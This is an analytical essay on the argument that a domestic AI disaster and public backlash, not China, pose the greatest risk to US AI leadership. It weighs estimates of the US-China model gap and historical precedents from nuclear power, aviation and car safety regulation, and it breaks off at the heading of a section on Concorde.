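# A domestic AI disaster as the greatest threat to US AI leadership

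## What is the argument, and what has to be true for it to hold?

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the US government treats AI as a contest between the two countries. Companies and officials who oppose new AI rules often warn that such rules would let China win. Some analysts who also want to beat China argue that the greatest danger to American AI is domestic. They think a major accident, an act of misuse or a wave of public anger would lead to restrictions that set the country back more than any Chinese advance, so caution would help it stay ahead.

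A *domestic AI disaster* is a large, visible harm inside the United States caused by the failure or misuse of an AI system. *Backlash* is public hostility strong enough to change laws, permits, purchases or investment, and it can arise with or without a disaster. A *setback* is the number of months by which American AI falls behind where it would otherwise have been.

### The "Chernobyl moment"

The clearest statement of the argument is *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment*. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published it on the law and security site Just Security on March 10, 2025. President Trump had recently told his advisers to write a plan to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance". CNAS accepted that goal and asked what could prevent the country from achieving it.

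The argument draws on the history of nuclear power. CNAS says the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima turned the public against reactors and stifled construction, and it expects a large AI incident to have the same effect. Americans are already more concerned than excited about AI. An incident would deepen that concern and lead voters to back "overly burdensome regulation", which would stall innovation. China could then "leapfrog" the United States in the economic and military uses of AI. CNAS also expects a disaster to discredit the American approach to AI abroad, leaving other countries to choose between European rules, which CNAS considers too heavy, and Chinese practice, which it associates with surveillance and censorship.

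CNAS names three fields where the disaster might occur. In cybersecurity, AI now writes a growing share of software, and hidden flaws in that code give hackers more to exploit. In biotechnology, future systems may surpass human experts and give many more people the know-how to make a biological weapon; CNAS cites OpenAI's warning that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help. The third field is critical infrastructure, but CNAS does not describe how a failure there would unfold.

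CNAS proposed light remedies, none of which would require companies to get permission to release a model. It wanted the government to preserve its AI Safety Institute, which was then facing deep staff cuts, and keep testing the most advanced models there. Security agencies and AI companies would jointly assess how those models could help an enemy's cyber, biological, nuclear and radiological programs. A central federal system would collect reports of AI incidents so that later rules could target specific faults. Government and industry would also agree in advance on who does what in a crisis.

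The proposal's modesty makes it easy for readers concerned with US competitiveness to accept, but leaves a gap in the argument. Incident reports and response plans would help officials react sensibly after a disaster, but would do much less to stop someone from making a virus. If a disaster would be as damaging as CNAS believes, a reader could fairly conclude that prevention deserves stronger measures. A later report, CNAS (2025), kept to the same middle course, urging preparation without onerous rules. The AI company Anthropic had made a related case for early, narrow regulation in 2024.

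### Who leads, and in what

AI leadership can mean having the best models or having the widest use of AI, which depends on *diffusion*, the spread of AI through a country's firms, government and daily life. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) writes that American companies are pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human mental abilities, while China cares more about practical applications. Analysts at JPMorganChase call the Chinese approach a bet that adoption and the integration of AI into physical systems will matter more in the end. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five separate races. They think that the United States may have a narrow lead in the race for AGI but that its position is far more precarious in the others, which include bringing AI into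 the economy and into national security agencies.

A backlash could damage US leadership in model development or in diffusion (how widely AI is used) and spare the other. A law capping the computing power companies may use to train a model would hold back the best models. Lawsuits, or hospitals and schools that stopped buying AI, would slow diffusion first, so the US might still have the strongest models in the world while fewer Americans used them.

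The United States leads in the best AI models, though analysts dispute by how much. Gul describes the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time, as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with dozens of Chinese firms behind them. The research group Epoch AI found that every frontier model from 2023 to late 2025 was American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. In spring 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then a leading Chinese model, was about eight months behind (CAISI 2026).

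Estimates of the US lead over China diverged in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that the model beat the newest American ones at building the visible parts of websites in tests by Arena, which ranks models by human votes. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, concluded that China had caught up.

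In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers found that K3 was behind the strongest American models at hacking. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks that asked for a working attack on browser software, K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the top American models did so on 20 tasks on average.

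Chris McGuire, who studies China and technology at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), looked at the same model and told CFR's president, Michael Froman, that China was six to eight months behind (*The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, 2026). Estimates still differed in the autumn. China Daily, a state newspaper, put the performance gap at about 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), while Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that export controls may push Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

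Some of the variation in estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models comes from how it is measured. A 3 percent difference in scores doesn't correspond to a fixed number of months. Votes on chat answers also make the gap look small. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* listed Anthropic at 1,503 Arena points in March 2026 and Alibaba, the highest Chinese firm, at 1,449, a difference at which voters would prefer the American model only about 58 percent of the time. Companies release models at intervals and two models rarely score the same, so matching a Chinese model with the nearest American one above or below it will misstate the gap. For this reason, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's releases and compare the lines. Six to eight months is a fair working figure for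 late 2026, with a much smaller gap, perhaps none, in chat and website design.

The US government wants to keep this lead for several reasons. American intelligence agencies concluded in March 2026 that China was "the most capable competitor in this field" and aimed to take the lead from the United States by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. McGuire expects the side with the better model to have a decisive advantage in future wars, and points to American operations in Iran, where the commanding admiral credited AI with cutting the time to identify a target from hours or days to seconds. Anthropic argues that democracies should lead because the leading countries will shape the rules and norms for AI.

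### Five claims in a chain

The argument comes down to five claims, each of which depends on the one before it.

1. A domestic AI disaster happens.
2. The public turns on AI because of it.
3. Politicians respond with restrictions that last.
4. The restrictions slow the United States more than they slow China.
5. The loss exceeds what a Chinese advance would cost.

In the summer of 2026, Froman asked McGuire whether a publicly reported and very damaging AI-driven cyberattack or accident would occur within a year, and McGuire said yes. Short of such an event, the best evidence for the claim would be a run of *warning shots*, incidents that do limited damage but show that a much worse one is possible. Years of wide use of much stronger models without serious harm would count against it. The absence of a disaster so far counts for less, because the models of 2024 were far weaker than today's.

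A disaster will turn the public against AI only if people see AI as the cause. Investigators might take months to trace a power cut to faulty AI-written code, and by then few people would be paying attention. Polls from before and after an incident could confirm the claim if hostility to AI stayed high for years and people also changed what they bought, used or voted for. The claim would be refuted if the hostility faded within weeks, or if people were angry at one company but kept using its rivals' AI products.

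The argument also holds only if a disaster leads to *panicked regulation*, meaning rules adopted in haste after a disaster or scare, and those rules last after the fear has passed. Moratoriums or licensing requirements still in force several years later would confirm this. Legislators could instead respond with hearings, a narrow fix or research funding, none of which would slow the industry much. They could also write good rules that made people more willing to use AI.

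The whole argument depends on the United States losing more than China would, but CNAS says less about this claim than about any other. The drop in reactor building after Three Mile Island, which CNAS cites, was global. A shock that slowed every country equally would delay the leader without changing its position. Supporters therefore have to show that China's government and public would react less than America's.

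The argument also requires that Chinese progress not depend on American progress. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China produces with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and *distillation*, the practice of training one model on another's answers. The more China depends on these American sources, the more an American slowdown would slow China as well. Suppose the United States leads by seven months and its progress stops for a year. If China keeps moving at the normal American pace, it ends the year five months ahead. If losing access to American models and chips halves China's speed, the United States is still one month ahead.

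Someone could accept all of this and still reject the final comparison. Calling a domestic disaster the *greatest* threat means comparing the expected loss from each danger, which is its probability multiplied by its size. Suppose, for illustration, that a disaster has an even chance of happening, that the public then has an even chance of turning on AI, and that lasting restrictions follow half of the time. The chance of those restrictions is then one in eight. If they set the United States back 16 months relative to China, the expected loss is two months, which a single strong Chinese release might match. With higher odds or a longer setback, the disaster would be the greater threat, so the word "greatest" depends on numbers that CNAS does not supply. The two dangers also reinforce each other. McGuire warns that China will cut corners on safety as long as it thinks it can catch up, and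 close pursuit gives American companies a similar reason to hurry.

### Accident, misuse and slow backlash

An accident is the kind of AI disaster most like Chernobyl, because the technology itself fails and people become suspicious of it and of those who built it.

CNAS's precedents are all accidents, but most of the harms it describes involve hackers or makers of biological weapons. After a deliberate attack, the public could direct its anger at the attackers instead of at AI. If Chinese state hackers used an American model to shut down a hospital network, many voters would demand a harder line on China, and some would want American AI built faster. Politicians might still restrict AI, but the natural step would be to limit who may use the strongest models. Leading American companies already hold back their most advanced models for fear of misuse, as McGuire notes, although no law requires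 them to.

In the slow version, the backlash builds without a disaster. McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash* (2026) predicts that AI will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. It cites two studies that found the capabilities of leading models have doubled about every four months since 2024, a rate that would make the best models at the 2028 election 250 times more capable than those of early 2026. McGuire expects voters to experience the effects as lost jobs, dangerous misuse and government monitoring. Federal agencies can already buy phone locations, payment records and browsing histories from commercial brokers without a warrant. Until recently, the volume of data protected people because nobody could read it all, but AI can. The public already dislikes the technology, and state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025.

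McGuire therefore concludes that Washington's habit of resisting regulation for the sake of competitiveness is "self-defeating", because each year of delay adds pressure and makes it more likely that the eventual rules will be a hasty reaction to a crisis, too weak to protect Americans and "devastating to U.S. competitiveness". After years of resentment, a moderate incident or a bad year for employment might be enough to cause that reaction, even without a catastrophe. This makes the slow version more probable than the other two and harder to refute, because almost any restrictive law could be taken as confirming it. A fair test would be whether hostility to AI produced laws, refused permits or canceled investment that measurably slowed American companies without any single event to set it off.

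McGuire proposes more than CNAS did. The government should be able to test models for safety before release, as it does with medicines, and the law should limit the government's use of AI to watch citizens. Taxes, retraining and income support should spread the gains from AI. Tighter controls should keep American chips, cloud computing and models out of Chinese hands.

McGuire insists that these aims do not inherently conflict. Sebastian Mallaby, also at CFR, sees a harder problem in having to stay ahead of China, prevent a catastrophe and reassure an anxious public all at once. In CFR's *The AI Trilemma*, he argues that the piecemeal measures on offer will not solve it.

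McGuire's own reasoning has some of that difficulty. In the interview with Froman, McGuire said that while China stays close it would be "extremely difficult politically, and potentially unwise" to adopt rules that let China materially narrow the gap, and that a president might soon have to choose between safe AI and American supremacy. McGuire proposes to widen the lead first, through export controls, and regulate once the larger lead allows it. An accelerationist, someone who wants AI built and deployed as fast as possible with few new rules, can accept the export controls and put off the regulation for as long as the lead stays at six to eight months.

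## Did accidents stop nuclear power?

Nuclear power is the argument's main precedent. In a Just Security article, CNAS linked the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island to a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide, and said that countries were more than 90 percent less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl in 1986. If that is right, one accident can stall a technology for a generation. But American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors four years before Three Mile Island, and researchers disagree about how much the two accidents mattered and which countries they affected.

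### Three Mile Island and the public

On March 28, 1979, a water pump stopped at one of the reactors at Three Mile Island, a power plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, but its fuel still gave off heat and needed cooling. A valve that had opened to relieve the pressure then failed to close, and nothing on the control panel showed this. Water escaped through the valve while the operators, unaware of the leak, shut off pumps that were supplying more. About half the core melted before engineers found and closed the valve.

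Very little radiation reached the public. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) gives the average dose within 16 kilometers of the plant as 0.08 millisieverts, compared with the roughly 2 millisieverts a European receives each year from natural sources. No study had found any effect on health. People were still frightened. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident, had opened two weeks earlier, and the nuclear regulator called for an evacuation because of a false radiation report, then withdrew the call.

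Before the Three Mile Island accident, about 60 percent of Americans supported nuclear power and 30 percent opposed it, according to *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. By 1984, CNAS says, nearly two-thirds opposed building more plants. The hostility lasted for decades before easing. The Capitol Forum's *Nuclear Won't Save the AI Buildout* reports that public approval of nuclear power is at its highest level in years. The National (2026) attributes the recovery to the passage of time and rising energy bills, which are partly due to AI's electricity use.

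Politicians reacted within weeks. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) recounts that President Carter, who had worked on naval reactors, privately called the accident minor but would not say so in public for fear of the anti-nuclear wing of the Democratic Party. He was asking for faster licensing of nuclear plants in March 1979, but by April he was calling nuclear power a "last resort". The commission he appointed to investigate the accident wanted to abolish the regulator and postpone new operating licenses.

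### Utilities had already stopped ordering

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, keeps count of reactor orders. EIA's *Annual Energy Review 2003* lists 259 reactors that American utilities ordered from 1953 onward, of which they later canceled 124. The orders for the 1970s look like this:

| Year | 1970 | 1971 | 1972 | 1973 | 1974 | 1975 | 1976 | 1977 | 1978 | 1979 |
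|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors ordered | 14 | 21 | 38 | 42 | 28 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Utilities ordered 108 reactors from 1972 to 1974 and only 13 in the next four years. Most Americans still favored nuclear power at the time, so public hostility is a poor explanation for the collapse.

The boom had rested partly on artificially low prices. In December 1963 a New Jersey utility ordered a 650-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek from General Electric at a fixed price of $66 million. Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* describes such sales as loss leaders meant to win the market. Westinghouse made similar offers, and other utilities joined in, which AIER (2026), a paper from a free-market research institute, calls a "bandwagon effect." It says the manufacturers' losses ended the fixed-price guarantees, leaving the plants' owners and their customers with the risk.

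They took on that risk just as costs began to rise. By the late 1960s, the cheaper American reactors cost around $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity and took three to five years to build, according to Palladium's *How America Lost the Atomic Age* (2023). The article dates the break in this trend to the early 1970s. The price of Black Fox, a two-reactor plant planned in Oklahoma, rose from $450 million in 1973 to $3.4 billion in 1979.

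Slower growth in demand for electricity also hurt the industry. Demand had grown by 6 or 7 percent a year in the 1960s, but the oil crisis of 1973–74 ended that rapid growth. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016. According to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*, about 500 would have covered actual consumption that year. High inflation and, from 1979, high real interest rates especially harmed nuclear plants, because their owners must pay for construction years before selling any power.

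*Was Three Mile Island the main driver of US nuclear power's decline?* (Koomey, 2013) concludes that it was not. Koomey and Nathan Hultman calculated that 40 percent of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

Poberejsky and Gex have a good reply, which is that abandoning a half-built plant can cost a utility far more than canceling one that exists only on paper. Before Three Mile Island, utilities had canceled only three reactors already under construction, but they canceled 32 between 1980 and 1984. Of the 94 reactors under construction at the time of the accident, utilities finished 52 and canceled 42. Some of those 42 would probably have failed without the accident, since interest rates were rising in the same years. The accident could have done direct damage to these projects, but there were far fewer of them than the 108 orders of the boom years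 would suggest.

Utilities had stopped ordering new nuclear plants by 1979, so permit figures can be a misleading measure of the effect of accidents. Regulators issued 23 construction permits in 1974 and, after 1979, none until 2012, a gap that Poberejsky and Gex call a de facto moratorium.

### Where the 72 percent comes from

CNAS attributes its figure to "statistical analysis". The figure most likely comes from Matthew Fuhrmann's *Splitting Atoms* (working paper 2011, article 2012). According to the abstract in beSpacific's *Working Paper*, Fuhrmann used data on plant construction in 123 countries from 1965 to 2000 and concluded that major accidents make countries substantially less likely to build reactors. The effect was strongest in democracies and in countries that had not invested in nuclear power before.

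Fuhrmann used a logit model, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. If the 72 percent comes from this model, CNAS has described it wrongly. A 72 percent cut would, for example, lower a country's chance of building from 10 percent to 2.8 percent. The figure would not measure the change in how many reactors the established nuclear countries build, and they account for most construction. The model also represents the accident with a variable that switches on after a certain date, so the accident's estimated effect includes the effects of whatever else changed at about that time, such as the second oil crisis.

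Csereklyei measured the capacity of the plants on which construction began each year in 31 countries between 1965 and 2009, which is closer to what CNAS claims. The model controlled for each country's energy use and construction starts in the previous year, the latter because countries that are already building tend to keep building. Since nobody knew in advance how long an accident's effect should last, Csereklyei tried 30,504 combinations of durations for each country, kept the one that fitted best, and pooled the results.

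Three Mile Island had no detectable worldwide effect. The estimate was −0.02, and if the accident had no effect, an estimate at least that large would turn up by chance 92 percent of the time. The estimate for Chernobyl was −0.82 and highly significant. It shrank to −0.54 but remained significant when Csereklyei allowed for a steady downward trend. In the United States alone, Three Mile Island had a very large negative effect that lasted until the data end in 2009, while Chernobyl had none. Adding interest rates and inflation to the US model barely changed the result.

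The signs of these estimates are more reliable than their sizes. In most years most countries began building no reactors, and the logarithmic scale that Csereklyei uses handles zeros badly. Csereklyei acknowledges that the search for the best-fitting durations also produced some absurd results, such as a lasting effect on China from a small Swiss accident in 1969. The American estimate will also pick up the collapse in reactor orders after 1974, because its variable for the 1979 accident switches on that year and stays on for 30 years. Construction begins some years after an order, so the collapse would have reached construction starts toward the end of the decade.

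Poberejsky and Gex make the strongest statistical case that Three Mile Island reduced US reactor construction. They compare the United States with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries that closely tracked it before 1979, and estimate that it would have about 200 more reactors today without the accident. Finishing the 42 abandoned plants would have supplied some of these, but the other 158 would have required new orders, and utilities had ordered only 13 reactors in the four years before the accident. The estimate also includes the effects of any other problems after 1979 that hurt American reactors but not foreign ones, so 200 is an upper bound at best.

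To explain why nuclear power never reached more countries, Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell (2021), in *Failing the formative phase*, studied when each of 79 countries connected its first sizable reactor to the grid between 1950 and 2018. They found that accidents played only a minor role, which contradicts Fuhrmann's finding that newcomers were especially sensitive to accidents. A country was more likely to start if its electricity demand was growing fast, its economy was large, it depended on imported energy and it was close to a major supplier such as the United States or the Soviet Union. By the early 1990s, few countries without reactors still met these conditions.

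If Csereklyei is right, the nuclear precedent supports CNAS's argument better than the figure CNAS chose, because an accident that hurt only the country where it happened would have let other countries move ahead.

### What Chernobyl changed

On April 26, 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, ran a badly planned safety test on a reactor with a dangerous design. The reaction sped up as the cooling water turned to steam, whereas in most reactors it would have slowed. Explosions blew off the reactor's cover, and because it had no containment building, the burning core spread radioactive material over much of Europe for about ten days. The authorities evacuated about 115,000 people in the first weeks and resettled another 200,000 later.

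Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, compared growth in the number of working reactors before and after the Chernobyl disaster in the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant or are building one. In the 15 that were democracies in 1985, growth fell by 0.7 to 1.2 reactors a year per country, depending on which other factors the calculation included. In the other 19, estimates ranged from no change to a fall of 0.3. Democracies had 294 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985, so they had much more growth to lose. The other 19 countries also include Bangladesh, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, which had no reactors in 1986.

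The study's weakness is that it counts reactors when they start operating. Poberejsky and Gex find that the average reactor takes about seven and a half years from the start of construction to commercial operation, and the order comes earlier still. Utilities had therefore ordered the reactors that opened in the early 1980s about a decade before. US utilities ordered so few reactors after 1974 that openings were bound to dry up by the end of the 1980s. EIA's count of usable American reactors kept rising after Chernobyl and peaked at 112 in 1990, as the last of the old orders came into service. A decision in 1986 not to order a reactor would have affected the count only in the 1990s, so such decisions are unlikely to explain a sharp break in 1986 itself.

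The same delay distorts the opposite claim. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a blog post about the study, notes that Three Mile Island seems to have had "very little effect on construction", since the number of American reactors kept climbing after 1979. But those reactors also came from old orders. The post also repeats an estimate that Chernobyl prevented 389 plants from being built worldwide. That number equals the study's smallest worldwide figure, 0.301 reactors a year, multiplied by 34 countries and 38 years, which assumes that the growth of the boom years would have continued everywhere until today.

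An accident can affect the count sooner by slowing plants already under construction. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian 2023), an earlier version of the work, attributes the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies. Brutschin and colleagues cite later research by Csereklyei and others that found no such delays. Chernobyl probably still reduced building outside the United States, because Csereklyei found the effect in construction starts, where the lag is much shorter. It cannot have ended American orders, which had stopped eight years earlier.

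Makarin and colleagues document a less obvious harm from the freeze on new construction. With fewer new plants opening, utilities in democracies ran old ones past their planned retirement dates, and older plants have more accidents.

### Who used the fear

Nuclear plants compete with coal, oil and gas, and Makarin and colleagues tested whether those industries used Chernobyl against nuclear power. They matched donations from fossil-fuel companies to 37,203 votes that members of Congress cast on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014, and compared each member's votes over time. Before Chernobyl, members who received more fossil-fuel money were no less likely to vote for nuclear power. Afterward, they were less likely to vote for nuclear power and more likely to vote against it. The change was largest on close votes and on the bills that mattered most to reactor investment.

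Fossil-fuel companies' political donations also rose relative to those of other companies, by about 40 percent in the 1986 election cycle and about 49 percent over the following decade, although both increases are only weakly statistically significant. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, the increase was about 145 percent.

A newspaper that had carried twice as much fossil-fuel advertising as another before the disaster published over 20 percent more articles against nuclear power after it. Fossil-fuel companies had not bought extra advertisements, and Makarin and colleagues suspect that editors were protecting their existing income.

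In Britain the link between money and politics was easier to see, because miners' unions openly sponsored some Labour members of Parliament. Chernobyl came a year after the miners had lost a long strike against Margaret Thatcher's government, which saw nuclear power as a way to depend less on coal miners. After the accident, the MPs sponsored by miners' unions each made about 0.13 more anti-nuclear speeches a month, when the average for all MPs was 0.02 a month. MPs sponsored by other unions showed no such change. The miners' MPs also did not become more concerned about hospitals, health or clean air, as they would have if they had been worried about public safety in general. Of the anti-nuclear speeches, 43 percent mentioned coal and only 10 percent mentioned Chernobyl.

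The British evidence on motive is persuasive. In the American data, donors may have been rewarding members who had already changed their minds. Neither study shows that the lobbying stopped any particular reactor, and in the United States the donors were attacking an industry that had won no orders since 1978. The evidence does support the claim that an accident makes existing opponents more effective. Politicians can also use an accident to justify what they already wanted to do. After Chernobyl, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum and the country closed its plants, but *The "go-stop-go" of Italian civil nuclear programs* (2017) suggests that the government may have welcomed an excuse to end a program that was already failing.

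The size of the reaction to an AI disaster would therefore depend partly on who had already been organizing against AI. AI has no single competitor as rich as the oil and coal companies were, but it has many critics who could lose out because of it.

### Rules and costs

Many historians and engineers blame the decline more on construction costs and safety rules than on the accidents. Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*, from Ohio State University, says that the accidents disrupted growth but that the American industry never solved its own technological and economic problems. American utilities bought many different designs, each of which needed its own license, while France kept its costs down with a few suppliers and large production runs. Even without a new American accident, the two newest American reactors, in Georgia, took 11 years and cost more than $30 billion against an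 expected $14 billion, according to Stanford Understand Energy.

Cost convincingly explains the collapse of orders in 1975, which no accident can explain. Regulation is harder to separate from the accidents, because part of it was a response to them. Reason's *The Political Sabotage of Nuclear Power* quotes Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favors nuclear power, on the "huge volume of regulations" that followed Three Mile Island and that reactor builders then had to master. Accelerationists cite the same rules as a warning about regulation in general. The causes combined at Ohio Edison's planned plant near Sandusky, which the company gave up in 1980 because new federal requirements had raised the cost and because it expected to sell less electricity.

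The stoppage then made reactors more expensive. With few plants under construction, fewer workers knew how to build them, and builders made costly mistakes. Poberejsky and Gex argue that the long gap after Three Mile Island forced the industry to start again with unfamiliar designs at high prices. If they are right, the accident caused some of the costs that seem to be a rival explanation for the stoppage. Their argument applies best to the 1990s and later, when electricity demand and cheap credit might otherwise have brought some orders back.

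The clearest cases of an accident stopping nuclear power involve plants that were already running, where construction costs were no longer a factor. After Fukushima, Japan shut down all 54 of its reactors, and only 12 were back in operation by February 2024. Germany canceled its planned license extensions within three days and three months later committed to closing every plant by 2022, though this revived a phase-out it had first agreed in 2000. Countries don't always keep such commitments. After Three Mile Island, Swedes voted in a referendum to end nuclear power by 2010, but about two-thirds of the country's plants were still running at the end of that year.

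The evidence suggests that Three Mile Island turned a slump into a much longer stoppage. Accidents had less effect where people needed the electricity. Csereklyei found that the effect of Chernobyl ended by 1995 in China, 1999 in India and 2005 in South Korea, and found no negative effect in Japan. American demand for AI is growing quickly, so a 30-year freeze looks unlikely even after a serious disaster. But nuclear power's troubles lasted for decades, and a small fraction of that delay would erase America's lead of six to eight months in the best AI models if China kept going.

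## Why did aviation and cars survive their accidents when Concorde did not?

Death tolls are evidently a poor guide to how much accidents will hurt a technology. Three Mile Island exposed the public to very little radiation, yet it helped stop American reactor building for a generation. Cars kill about 40,000 Americans a year, and no serious politician wants to ban them.

### Dread, unfamiliarity and signals

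The best-known explanation comes from the psychologist Paul Slovic, who summarized a decade of research in *Perception of risk* (1987). His team asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as whether exposure is voluntary, how soon the harm appears and how well scientists understand it. Many of these ratings rose and fell together, so a statistical method called factor analysis could reduce them to two main dimensions. The first, *dread*, is high when people feel unable to control a hazard, when it could kill many of them at once, and when it endangers people who get none of the benefit. The second, unfamiliarity, is high when a hazard is new, invisible, slow to cause harm or poorly understood.

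Nuclear power scored near the extreme on both. In Slovic's comparison of how groups ranked the risks of 30 activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first, while experts put it twentieth because they judged mainly by expected deaths per year. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity* describes a survey of some 90 hazards in which people considered dynamite deadly but fairly controllable, and microwave ovens poorly understood but unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Cars caused few of the worries that nuclear power did.

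Slovic also proposed that accidents have a *signal value*, which is how much they seem to reveal about worse ones to come. A train wreck that kills many people disturbs society little beyond the victims' families and friends, because people understand trains. A small accident at a reactor or a genetics laboratory can have enormous consequences if people take it as a sign of a coming catastrophe. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn et al., 1988), which Slovic co-wrote, added that social and institutional processes can magnify or dampen the reaction. The fossil-fuel donors and newspapers that turned against nuclear power after Chernobyl are an example.

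On this theory, accidents should do most harm to a new technology that few people use, that people cannot control and that might kill thousands. Nuclear power fits, but it is a weak test because it was one of the cases Slovic set out to explain. Aviation is a better test because flying is familiar, but a crash kills many helpless people at once. Accidents should do least harm to cars, and more harm to the first passenger jets and supersonic jets, which few people had flown in, than to ordinary planes.

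### Airline passengers came back within weeks

Plane crashes put people off, but not for long. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) compared airlines' traffic after fatal crashes with estimates of what it would otherwise have been. It found little or no loss before 1978, when the federal government began to give up control of fares and routes. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991), a review of the research, reports that for 13 later crashes, the traffic lost over four months added up to 10 to 15 percent of one normal month's traffic. Across the 62 crashes with passengers on board, the airline's shares fell by an average of 1.3 percent on the first trading day, or about $12 million in 1990 dollars.

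Thirteen crashes are too few for a precise estimate, and the loss of traffic was only marginally significant. The result for rival airlines is more informative, because they should have lost passengers too if a crash made people afraid of flying in general. Borenstein and Zimmerman found no clear change in rivals' traffic. Rose's explanation amounts to saying that crashes have low signal value. People already expect flying to carry some risk, so one more crash need not change their opinion of it.

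Regulators can do more financial damage than frightened passengers. In May 1979, two months after Three Mile Island, an engine tore off a McDonnell Douglas DC-10 as it took off from Chicago, and 273 people died. The manufacturer lost about 10 percent of its market value in four days. Shares in American Airlines, which operated the plane, fell 2 percent, too little to distinguish from chance. Then the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded every DC-10. McDonnell Douglas lost another 10 percent, American lost 5.3 percent and other airlines with DC-10s lost 2.9 percent, while airlines without them were unaffected.

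Passengers hardly reacted to the crash. On a sample of 18 routes, the DC-10's share of travelers did not change systematically between the six months before the crash and the six months after. When another DC-10 crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989, about one in three people who would normally have booked the plane avoided it in the first two weeks. Within eight weeks, its share of bookings was back to within 10 percent of the old level.

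The FAA could lift the 1979 grounding after 37 days because investigators had found the cause. To save time, mechanics had been removing the engine together with its mount, which cracked the structure that held both to the wing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates such causes but cannot write rules or punish anyone. Congress made it fully independent in 1975 so that it could criticize the FAA. Courts may not use its conclusions in suits for damages, which makes companies more willing to cooperate. Because every type of airliner needs an FAA certificate, the agency can then order all operators of that type to make the same repair.

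Much of this system came about because of accidents. In 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed 128 people. Congress paid for better radar control and in 1958 created the agency that became the FAA. By 1970, airline traffic had more than tripled. Small commuter airlines had a worse safety record than the large carriers until the FAA tightened their rules on training, maintenance and equipment in 1978. Their passenger death rate fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85, and Rose attributes much of the improvement to the rules.

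Savage, a transport economist at Northwestern University, notes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety. An airline that raised fears about a rival's planes might make people afraid of its own too. Coal companies did not face this risk when they campaigned against reactors.

### Drivers outnumbered the opponents of cars

Many Americans hated cars before most of them owned one. In the 1920s, drivers killed thousands of children on city streets, and some cities held parades in memory of the dead. In 1923, about 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition to fit every car in the city with a device that would limit it to 25 miles per hour. Car dealers campaigned against the proposal, and voters rejected it. Americans owned about 8 million cars in 1920 and 23 million in 1930, so each year more voters were drivers. Driving also scores low on Slovic's scales because people choose to drive,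 they feel in control at the wheel, and a crash seldom kills more than a few of them.

The federal government did not regulate car design seriously until 1966, when crashes were killing about 50,000 people a year. In 1965, the lawyer Ralph Nader had published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused manufacturers of neglecting safety and singled out the Chevrolet Corvair, whose rear suspension could make drivers lose control. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and its president had to apologize at a Senate hearing in March 1966. That summer, both chambers of Congress unanimously passed a safety bill. The law let the government set safety standards for new cars and required manufacturers to notify owners of defects.

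Congress acted within months of a scandal, which comes close to the panicked regulation that CNAS fears, yet Americans kept buying cars. They did stop buying the Corvair, and GM dropped it in 1969, three years before federal testers concluded that it handled no worse than similar cars. In the half-century after the law passed, deaths per mile driven fell by about 80 percent. The law was only partly responsible, because the rate had been falling since the 1920s, and the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers of safer cars took more risks.

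The 1966 law covered every car sold in the United States, so Volkswagen and Toyota had to obey it too. Rules on the sale or use of AI would also apply to Chinese models in the American market, but a limit on how companies train models would apply only to those that train them in the United States.

### Concorde was in trouble long before it crashed

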